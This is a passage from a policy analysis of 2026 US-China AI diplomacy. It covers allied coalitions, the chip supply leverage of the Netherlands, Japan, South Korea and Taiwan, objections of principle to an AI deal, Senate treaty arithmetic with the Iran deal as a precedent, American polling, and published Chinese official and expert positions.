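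The newest text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, signed four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Its ten signatories include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect from theft and "acquisition by hostile actors", and reaffirms their cooperation in enforcing their own controls. Even among allies, Trump's term "super intelligence" needed a footnote explaining that it means artificial intelligence for some participants.

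The declaration is the closest thing the bloc has to a shared view of what to withhold from China, but it contains nothing about what to ask China for.

### Telling partners to choose

In July 2026 Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 29 founding members. The State Department responded by drafting a letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement, warning them that they could not belong to both camps. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both coalitions.

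Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, described the letter on 15 August as an unsent demand. Reuters could not determine when officials planned to send it or whether they might change it first, and the State Department would not comment on leaked documents. The letter therefore shows what some officials wanted rather than a settled policy. AI Central points out that a country could join both coalitions without formally contradicting itself, because Pax Silica covers physical supplies and China's organisation covers standards and training.

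The letter would do little to produce a common position on a deal. Its purpose is to keep partners away from a Chinese institution, and a partner can comply without having any opinion on what the United States should seek from China. About six weeks after the report appeared, the United States and China announced their own AI dialogue. An ally could reasonably ask why it should avoid AI diplomacy with China while the United States was pursuing it.

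### What the allies have said about a deal with China

None of the five main allies appears to have published what it wants from a US-China agreement on AI. The best evidence of European views is a statement that 22 political leaders issued on 21 September 2026, three days before Xi's talks at the White House. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories include Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten, German chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

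The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". This goes further than anything Washington and Beijing have discussed in public. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and neither were Japan and South Korea. The statement stayed open to others, so a government that had not signed in September did not necessarily object to it.

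| Member of the US bloc | Pax Silica | September call for control, at launch | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Did not sign | Signed |
| Japan | Member | Did not sign | Signed |
| South Korea | Member | Did not sign | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Member | Did not sign | Signed |
| Netherlands | Member since June 2026 | Signed | Did not sign |
| European Union | Member since June 2026 | Commission president signed | Did not sign |
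| Taiwan | Guest | Did not sign | Did not sign |

None of the members in the table signed both of the later texts, but this exaggerates any split between Europeans who want international oversight and a group closer to Washington that wants secure supplies. The San Francisco meeting was a "founders retreat", and the EU and the Netherlands had joined the coalition only in June, so they may not have had the chance to sign. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both texts, which suggests that the two are compatible.

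### Whether Washington consulted anyone before the 2026 summits

There is no public evidence that the United States consulted Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom or the EU about AI before the summits in Beijing, Washington or Shenzhen, though it had good opportunities to do so. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that in September Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, talked for about eight hours in New York, partly about a way to notify each other of AI incidents. The leaders who wanted governments to share incident reports launched their call around the same time, on the margins of the UN General Assembly. In November the Pax Silica partners met American officials in San Francisco the weekend before the Shenzhen summit.

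American and allied diplomats may have privately discussed what to seek from China. The NPT interpretations stayed out of public view for more than a year, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such talks took place. But the 2023 chip arrangement leaked within hours, and allied governments have an incentive to tell voters that Washington listened to them. Some sign of a full common position on AI would probably have become public by now, though routine briefings by American embassies might have gone unreported.

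### What each ally can offer, and what it stands to lose

The table gives each partner's main source of influence. The fears are mostly inferred from each partner's economy and security, since few governments state their fears openly.

| Partner | What it can supply or withhold | What it has reason to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips | Losing Chinese sales under controls that Washington later trades away |
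| Japan | Chipmaking machines and the light-sensitive chemicals used with them | A US-China bargain that weakens American support in Asia |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips | Losing the use of Samsung's and SK Hynix's large factories in China |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of nearly all the leading AI chips | Becoming part of the price of a deal that it cannot join |
| United Kingdom | An AI Security Institute with experience of testing frontier models | Rules written without it, and less access to American models |
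| European Union | A large market and a law, the AI Act, that covers powerful models wherever companies build them | A US-China standard that undercuts its own rules |

These sources of influence matter for different kinds of deal. Washington and Beijing can affirm a principle or install a telephone line without any ally's help. They would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to cap the number of advanced chips in the world, because a cap fails if one supplier keeps selling outside it. Testing falls between these cases. Werbach notes that the United Kingdom and Singapore have made evaluating AI systems central to their national strategies, and that tests would have to be standardised across borders to be effective. Washington has its own testing centre, so British help would be useful but not essential.

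Europe has less influence than its industries suggest. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power, and that the US National Security Strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. The Dutch government controls ASML's export licences, while the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models, so an American negotiator can deal with each separately.

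Allies also depend on the United States for AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models for people who were not US nationals, AI Central reports. The suspension lasted about 18 days. Businesses in allied countries learned that Washington could cut them off at short notice, and Chinese models, which cost 60 to 90 percent less per unit of text than their leading American equivalents, were an obvious alternative. An ally in that position may avoid quarrelling with Washington over China, and may also want a promise of continued access before it agrees to anything.

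### What a common position would require

The 1979 decision dealt with one type of missile, and a common position on AI would also need a narrow aim. The best candidate is warning of serious incidents. The leaders who signed the September call and the two presidents all want some form of it, and the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two powers to try to notify each other of incidents and leave comprehensive governance aside. The bloc has not adopted a narrow aim, but it could agree, for example, that Washington will pass on any Chinese warning that affects an ally and will carry an ally's warning to Beijing.

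There is less evidence that the United States is willing to consult its allies. Werbach argues that the Trump administration now defines "American AI" by who controls the chips and models rather than by the commitments allies accept in order to join. On that view, allies are mainly customers or suppliers, and Washington has little reason to ask what they want from China. The San Francisco signatories did propose five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience where that conversation could begin. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver over six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). That timeline suggests results around May 2027, long after Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami. Washington consults its partners on supply chains, but there is no sign that it consults them on its diplomacy with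 China.

The members would also have to agree on the danger, and at present they do so only in part. In 2023, all of them except Taiwan endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about catastrophic harm. They have since emphasized different risks. In September the Dutch and EU leaders wrote about AI systems that evade safeguards and break into real systems, whereas the San Francisco signatories worried about theft, coercion and hostile control of ports and networks. Trump has called the wider alarm about AI a "hoax", according to The Tribune. Governments that fear China's use of AI will want controls to stay tight, while those that fear AI itself may be willing to loosen some controls in return for Chinese restraint. A moral objection to any bargaining with Beijing would widen this gap.

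Members that lose from a deal would want compensation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit on chip sales is worth 10 points to each of five members, but one of them also loses 14 points in trade. Together they gain 36 points, but that member ends up 4 points worse off and has reason to refuse. The other four could each give it 1 point to cover its loss and still keep 9. Governments find such transfers difficult because the gains are in shared security, while the losses fall on particular companies.

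South Korea's experience shows how uncertain the compensation can be. When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year exemption for their factories in China, and a year later it made the exemption open-ended. In 2025 it replaced the exemption with annual approvals. Pax Silica members get access to shared investment projects, according to The Jerusalem Post, but the coalition has not announced a fund to cover lost sales in China, so this condition is mostly unmet.

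Finally, somebody has to convene the right governments. NATO had standing committees in 1979. The G7 brings together the United States, Japan, Britain and the EU, and in October 2023 its leaders issued a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. This informal allied text came two days before the Bletchley Declaration, which China joined, although the G7 asked nothing of Beijing in it. But South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands are not G7 members. Pax Silica includes nearly all the relevant suppliers, but also Kazakhstan, which has joined China's organisation and could hardly help draft a confidential position on what to ask of Beijing. A smaller group within Pax Silica would be easiest to convene, and the 2023 arrangement among three governments shows that a group of that size can be enough for a single subject.

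### Would Washington simply deal with Beijing alone?

The rival view is that the president will settle matters with Xi and inform the allies afterwards. The record so far supports this view, since the Geneva talks, the Lima statement, the incident channel and the Shenzhen conversation were all bilateral. The Tribune's commentary describes the result as a "private room" for the two leading powers, built while other governments were asking for a multilateral system. Trump also favours personal diplomacy. He told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would stay out of trouble while the two men were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

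When Richard Nixon announced in July 1971 that he would visit China, the Japanese prime minister had learned of it only minutes earlier. The visit went ahead, but the surprise led Japan to make its own arrangements, and it established diplomatic relations with Beijing in September 1972, more than six years before the United States did. An ally that isn't told about an AI deal in advance might likewise negotiate with China on its own, or feel less bound by American chip controls.

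Even the precedents for allied consultation partly support the rival view. Washington drafted the core of the NPT with Moscow before the allies sent their questions, and it imposed its chip controls before it won over the Dutch and the Japanese. The 1979 case is the only one in which the allies settled their aims before the main negotiation began. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the explanation that Washington consults early when it needs the allies to carry out its plan, and later when their objections would only be inconvenient.

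If that explanation is right, the order of events will depend on what a deal contains. In practice, the president does not need a common position with allies for a joint statement, and he has already gone ahead without one. He does not need one for an incident channel between two capitals either, although the breach in Australia suggests the channel would be more useful if it included allies.

A limit on development would be different because it would depend on allies' chip controls. To tighten or cap the supply of chips under a deal with China, the United States would need new rules from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, as well as cooperation from Taiwan. Those governments could refuse, or delay for most of a year as they did in 2023, so a president who announced a cap before consulting them would be promising something he could not deliver alone. The United States could offer to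 relax its own chip controls without their consent, but Dutch and Japanese companies would then demand the same freedom, and the common controls might collapse.

Even then, Washington might not consult the allies first. Trump and Xi could agree on an outline and leave their officials to obtain allied cooperation before it took effect, much as American officials did with the NPT. The allies would then be negotiating how to carry out a deal whose purpose they had not chosen. The forecast's order would hold only if Washington consulted them before the outline existed. The clearest sign of this would be an American request for their views before Miami or the next round of the AI dialogue.

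## What do objections of principle block, and what do they only delay?

A Dutch minister who fears that ASML will lose Chinese customers objects to the terms of a deal, and compensation might change her mind. A US senator who thinks his country should never sign anything with the Chinese Communist Party objects on principle, so better terms would not win him over. Negotiators have to find enough votes without him, wait for him to leave office, or choose a form of agreement that does not need a Senate vote.

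Many objections that sound like matters of principle depend on facts. Someone who refuses to sign an agreement because nobody can check compliance ought to reconsider if inspectors learn how to. One way to tell such objections from those of principle is to ask what new evidence or change of wording would win the objector's support.

### Signing what nobody can check

The R Street Institute advises Washington to talk to Beijing but sign nothing, because it thinks an outsider cannot tell whether a research programme obeys an AI treaty. Counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, reveals little about what it can do. The institute also worries that talks drift into binding limits before anyone has decided that limits are wise.

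The best reply is that some parts of AI development are easy to see. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that large data centres, advanced chip factories and power supplies are more observable than ordinary software work. He recommends starting with narrow obligations and limited inspections. This reply works better for a cap on chips than for a rule about what the chips compute. Friedman also criticises Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to supervise AI development jointly, and reports that by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and monitoring is either not started or not on track. R Street's factual claim about limits on development is therefore mostly right for now, but engineering work on inspection and monitoring could change that.

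Better inspection might not fully satisfy R Street, because the group also warns negotiators against "verifiable metrics" and fears that any limit on American companies would help others catch up. Its preference for unsigned promises is harder to defend, since the United States would lose as much ground to secret Chinese cheating under an informal pause as under a treaty. Informality would only make it easier to leave once the cheating was discovered.

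The institute accepts hotlines, voluntary norms and efforts to reach a consensus on military AI. It would accept almost everything that Washington and Beijing have agreed to so far.

### Dealing with the Communist Party

Since 2011, annual spending laws have barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special clearance. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman from Virginia who got the ban passed, cited Chinese espionage, but he also called cooperation a moral issue and asked whether the United States would have run a joint programme with Stalin.

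An AI deal could strengthen the Chinese Communist Party. Friedman notes that the Party sees AI as a way to manage social stability and increase state power. Concessions on chips or research might improve the Party's army and its surveillance of people who would have no say in the deal, and a joint role in governing AI would give it prestige.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has in effect answered Wolf's question about Stalin. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, and its governance team compares such an agreement to wartime coalitions between enemies. Winston Churchill had opposed communism all his life, but he sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in June 1941, without taking back anything he had said about the Soviet regime. China's Communists and Nationalists also formed an uneasy alliance against Japan.

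This reply is only as good as the comparison between superintelligence and an invading army. In 1941 nobody doubted that the German army existed. MIRI concedes that people could object that the AI threat is not clear, external or possible to defeat, but expects the threat to become clearer with time. The wartime alliance also helped to leave Stalin in control of half of Europe, which Wolf could fairly count against the alliance.

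The analogy is unnecessary for a small agreement such as an incident channel, which gives the Party very little. The United States also does not appear to have traded access to chips for the 2026 understandings. It moved to tighten its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times. The objection becomes much more serious if a later deal loosens those restrictions.

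Wolf's law also shows that Congress can make informal cooperation awkward, but a president who insists on holding talks has a constitutional argument for doing so. The law covered the White House science office, which spent about $3,500 in 2011 on hosting Chinese officials for talks in Washington. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not use a spending law to control the president's diplomacy, but Congress's auditors concluded a few weeks later that the office had broken the law.

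### Limits on American technology

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His reason is the race with China. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November, according to Frudd. Bessent made a defensive version of the argument the same day, saying that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On this view, any limit that slows American laboratories makes the United States less safe.

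Trump has said that he wants moderate safety regulations and objects to those that would cost too much, so his objection is partly to terms rather than principle. At home, he has agreed with technology executives on voluntary measures that include independent evaluations of models, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. He does seem to reject on principle a worldwide regulator with authority over American companies.

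His argument also depends on the American lead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on Plan A, puts that lead at perhaps eight months, and its author is unsure whether the lead will grow or shrink. One of the plan's creators replied that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, an American president might come to see mutual limits as protection. But Beijing might then lose interest, so the change in the facts would not necessarily produce an agreement.

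While Trump is president, this objection probably rules out a cap on development in any legal form, but not a joint statement or a promise to warn of accidents. It also makes a common position harder to reach, because the European leaders who issued the September call for control want governments to explore the kind of international institution he dislikes.

### Two powers deciding for everyone else

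Critics in other countries complain that Washington and Beijing are settling the rules in private. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a deeper version of this complaint about Plan A, which explains at length how the two powers would monitor each other but not how they would decide what to prohibit. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not. The US president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees.

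The critic thinks an agreement should replace such contests of strength with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is supposed to do. But any procedure acceptable to either the United States or China would tend to be unacceptable to the other. The two could not break a tie between themselves, and neither would be happy to let other countries break it. On this argument, the lack of a procedure reflects a disagreement that drafting cannot fix.

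The Plan A author who replied said that openness about research, with governments handling disputes case by case, would still be much better than the current situation, and invited the critic to propose a better structure. The reply is reasonable for a first agreement, but it does not reassure a country that would have to obey decisions it had no part in.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and denies that right to every other member. About 190 countries joined anyway, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. Most governments therefore treated unequal power as an objection to terms, which concessions could settle. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and later built nuclear weapons. Its objection was closer to one of principle, and it kept India out without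 stopping the treaty.

This objection cannot block an informal agreement between two governments, because they need nobody else's consent. It could delay a worldwide treaty, and it gives allies a reason to agree on a common position early.

It also conflicts with the demand for verification. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A's monitoring would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. The treaty inspections needed to satisfy people who distrust Beijing may therefore alarm those wary of their own government.

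### A weak deal that makes the race look safe

Some people who want strong limits fear that a summit statement would persuade the public that leaders had dealt with the danger. MIRI's position tends toward this view, although the group does not reject small agreements outright. It argues that keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists is not enough, since superpowers and large companies could build it themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. For anyone with these aims, requiring a human to approve major military operations does not address the main problem.

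The 1963 test ban supports the fear that a limited deal will weaken demand for a stronger one, since it ended the fallout that had made the public demand a full ban. Friedman's case for gradual steps is the best reply. Governments that have run a limited inspection or a crisis hotline know more about each other when they attempt something larger. Refusing a weak deal also does not by itself produce a strong one.

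Past arms control cases offer some evidence about which effect is larger. Informal promises led to treaties mostly when negotiators were already working on a treaty. Someone worried about false comfort could therefore ask for a dated next step or a clearer rule. Either request would turn an objection of principle into one about terms. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, for example, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime.

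These objectors have little power over an informal agreement, but they could matter in a treaty vote. In 1979, Senators George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire warned Jimmy Carter that they might not support SALT II because it did too little to reduce weapons. Other senators already thought it restrained the Soviet Union too little. Senators with opposite aims can together supply the 34 votes needed to defeat a treaty.

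### Commitments without the Senate

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, is the best-known recent defender of the view that a president should not make a major commitment to an adversary without Congress. The Constitution requires broad consent for treaties because they can bind the country long after a president has left office. A political commitment can have some of the same effects in practice, since a later president could not easily restart laboratories that companies had closed because of a promise to China.

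One reply to this objection is that presidents have always made political commitments, which leave Congress free to legislate as it likes. That reply is persuasive for a hotline but much less so for a pause on development. A fair test of the principle behind the objection is whether senators apply it to presidents of their own party.

The table shows what each objection can stop in the politics of late 2026. The entries are judgements.

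| Objection | Common position | Informal agreement | Treaty | Fact on which it depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signature without checks | Does not block | Blocks limits on development | Blocks | Governments cannot verify a limit on AI |
| No deal that strengthens the Communist Party | Blocks if a key ally holds it | Blocks only if the president holds it | Could block | The deal helps the Party more than it reduces danger |
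| No international limits on American technology | Delays | Blocks limits on development | Blocks | The United States leads and can stay ahead |
| No rule by two powers | Encourages | Does not block | Delays, and keeps some countries out | No fair way to decide disputes exists |
| No weak deal | Does not block | Does not block | Could cost votes | Small deals reduce pressure for larger ones |
| No major commitment without the Senate | Does not block | Weakens | Does not block | Political commitments are hard to reverse |

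### The arithmetic of 34 senators

The Senate's rules turn some of these objections into reasons for informality. If all 100 senators vote, 34 opponents can defeat a treaty.

Opponents can defeat a treaty with 34 votes in the Senate, but a political commitment needs no vote, so they have to pass a law against it. That requires a majority in both houses and usually 60 senators to bring the bill to a vote. If the president vetoes the bill, opponents need two-thirds of each house to override the veto, which is 67 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives. The commitment therefore survives if 34 senators support the president.

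| Senators who support the deal | Treaty | Agreement approved by Congress | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Passes | Passes if the House agrees | Stands |
| 62 | Fails | Passes if the House agrees | Stands |
| 50 | Fails | Fails | Stands |
| 36 | Fails | Fails | Stands after a veto |
| 30 | Fails | Fails | Falls if two-thirds of the House also oppose it |

If between 34 and 66 senators share an objection, they will stop a treaty but not the deal itself. A president who still wants an agreement then has a reason to make it informal, so the senators who insist most firmly on their right to approve a deal may have no vote on it.

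The calculation covers only whether the commitment survives. A president also needs money and legal powers to carry it out. Congress could do more damage to a bargain over chips by writing export controls into law, which would leave the president with less to trade, but it would need enough votes to override a veto.

### The Iran nuclear deal as a test

In March 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating with Iran, Cotton and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" any agreement Congress had not approved. The 47 signers were 13 more than the number needed to defeat a treaty, but 20 fewer than the number needed to override a veto.

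Obama made the Iran nuclear deal a set of informal political commitments, but its terms were specific. Iran accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and numerical limits on its uranium and centrifuges, and in return the other governments lifted sanctions.

The review law that Congress passed that spring gave it a chance to disapprove the deal. Senators supported the law 98 to 1, with only Cotton against it. But the law required opponents to find the votes, and in September, 58 senators tried to bring a resolution of disapproval to a final vote, two short of the 60 they needed. Approving a treaty would have taken 67 votes, so the opposition that failed to stop the informal agreement would have blocked a treaty with the same content.

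The senators' warning came true in May 2018, when Trump withdrew and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The deal had been in full operation for just under 28 months. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, compared with the deal's ceiling of 3.67 percent.

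Making the deal a treaty would not by itself have saved it, because Trump could have withdrawn from a treaty too. A treaty would have been safer mainly because of the support needed to approve it. Even if every member of the Democratic caucus had voted for it, it would have required 21 Republican votes, and a deal with that many Republican supporters would have been a less attractive target for a Republican president.

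The Iran deal fits the claim that objections push deals towards informality, though it is only one case and Obama had other reasons for keeping it informal. It also shows that objectors can reduce the value of an agreement they cannot block by promising to undo it, which gives the other government reason to expect less from it. China helped negotiate the deal, so its diplomats saw the American withdrawal first-hand.

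Republicans led the opposition to the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, when the president was a Democrat, and they may be slower to write to Beijing against an AI deal made by Trump. Trump could probably also win more Republican senators' support for a treaty than a Democrat could, if he wanted one. His successor in January 2029 would still be free to leave an informal deal.

### What Congress has done about AI talks

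The clearest request for a deal came on 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's talks at the White House. Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They wanted standards for testing, human control of autonomous systems and technical verification of any agreement. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that all 17 were Democrats and that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development.

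The senators treated verification as a term to negotiate, whereas R Street treats the lack of it as a reason not to sign. The senators also answered the complaint about rule by two powers, writing that AI safety will need many countries but that the effort has to start with the United States and China. "Formal agreement" could mean a treaty or another binding form.

Seventeen senators are 50 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty. Democrats and their allies held 47 Senate seats in 2025 and 2026, so even a united caucus would have needed 20 Republicans. Seventeen is also only half of the 34 senators needed to protect a political commitment from Congress, but an informal deal that Trump made himself would very likely attract enough Republicans to reach 34.

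*US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties backed keeping the American lead in AI at a congressional hearing in June 2026. A senator can consistently want both that lead and a channel for discussing AI incidents with China. A mutual pause is harder to reconcile with keeping the lead, unless the pause preserves the gap, which would give Beijing little reason to accept it.

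Congress has left the president almost complete freedom in the talks. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligence, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The bill would restrict American developers even if China did not restrict its own. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the two pending bills on human judgment in military AI, Frudd reports, and they could make part of the Shenzhen understanding US law.

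### What Americans tell pollsters

In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Around 80 percent of adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half rated competition with China that highly.

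Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. El Balad reports that 69 percent in the same survey said it was important to keep competing with China on AI. Many people evidently want both, so they give senators no clear guidance on a treaty that would force a choice between the two.

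The answers change a good deal with the wording when pollsters mention other countries:

- A YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters in September 2026 offered a choice between working with China to reduce AI risks and winning the AI race as fast as possible. According to the China Review News Agency, 85 percent chose to work with China. Two organisations that campaign on nuclear and security issues, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media, commissioned the poll.
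- A Fox News poll in May 2026 asked whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports 51 percent for coordination and 49 percent for acting alone, a tie given the margin of error. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.
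- In a Politico poll in September 2026, respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Blaze Media reports that 48 percent in that poll wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted to continue. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 44 percent chose a pause and 40 percent chose to continue.
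- Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said this might give China the lead, as Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

None of these questions describes an actual agreement with concessions on both sides. The YouGov wording makes cooperation sound as if it requires no concessions, while the Fox News question does not mention any danger that coordination might reduce. The answers are better evidence that most voters would accept talks than that they would accept a particular deal.

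American views of China are also mixed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found in July 2025 that a majority favoured cooperation and engagement with Beijing, though Republicans still focused on limiting China's rise. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans by American Compass (2026), a conservative group that wants tighter chip controls, respondents saw China as a rival or adversary rather than a potential partner. People can favour cooperation with a country they see as a rival, as Americans who supported arms control with the Soviet Union did.

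The best polling evidence for a treaty concerns weapons. The University of Maryland asked people about a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and have an international agency enforce the ban. It gave them arguments for and against the treaty, including that enemies might use such weapons anyway. Seventy-four percent supported it, down from 81 percent in 2024. Support was similar among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent). Republican voters who dislike international coordination in general may therefore accept a specific ban, even one with an enforcement agency. But the proposed treaty was worldwide, and one with China alone might be less popular.

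## What would China want from an informal agreement or a treaty?

American politics limits what a president can offer, but Xi also has to want the deal. His government has said more about its principles than about the terms it wants. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that China has not published a clear agenda for the AI dialogue. This has left the United States to shape many of the proposed items (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

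### What Chinese leaders say in public

Xi set out his AI policy at length in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, putting openness and economic growth first and safety second (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). On safety, he asked for laws, risk assessments, early warning and emergency plans, and compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that he also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, and that observers took this as a reference to American chip controls.

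Human control of AI is the part of this position that Beijing repeats most often. It is also the easiest to agree on, because it requires no particular action. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official account of the Shenzhen meeting, has one sentence on the subject, followed by a warning about Taiwan.

On 28 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. He called those talks an integral part of the wider relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That link makes the dialogue vulnerable to disputes over other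 subjects, as in July 2024, when China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan.

China also has its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its founding members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Xi has separately promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. These offers give Beijing a following among governments that have little say in American-led groups, and a reason to avoid a deal with Washington that appears to exclude those governments.

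Chinese officials have been hostile to proposals to slow AI down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and for cooperation with China to achieve it. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Guo answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" serve nobody, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

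Amodei's plan would have slowed the race while keeping the United States ahead. China's response is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a pause on equal terms. But Beijing has not proposed such a pause, and it has economic reasons not to. It wants AI used throughout Chinese industry, and before Xi's speech it expected the AI sector to grow by more than 30 percent in 2026.

### What Chinese experts disagree about

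Chinese concern about AI risk predates the 2026 summits. At Davos in January 2025, one of the Communist Party's seven top officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing consultancy. Later that year Xi raised AI with Trump, but the American government did not acknowledge the discussion (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*).

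Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises views that several scholars published around Trump's visit in May 2026. None of them speaks for the government. The strongest warning came from analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security. They said that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States have the means to lead a response.

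Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to build on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and turning its principle into detailed operating rules. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the United States and China would have to agree on which uses to forbid. His colleague Xiao calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises and exchanges on how to test models.

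Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sets stricter conditions. She supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that Washington defines alone. She also warns that governments could use AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. She wants developing countries to have a say in the rules.

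China's minister of state security has expressed both fear of AI and suspicion of American motives. ABC News reports that he called in September for China to build systems to manage AI risks faster. The Insider, a Russian news site, citing The Washington Post, reports that he also wrote that some countries use the language of national security to restrict others' access to technology. A Chinese official can believe both that AI might escape human control and that Washington would use this danger to keep China behind. Such an official would look closely at who writes an agreement's definitions and who inspects whom.

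The published views probably make China look more eager for a deal than it is. Scholars who meet foreigners and write around the time of a summit have reason to sound constructive, and the officials who allocate chips and research money rarely publish their doubts.

### What chip controls do to the bargain

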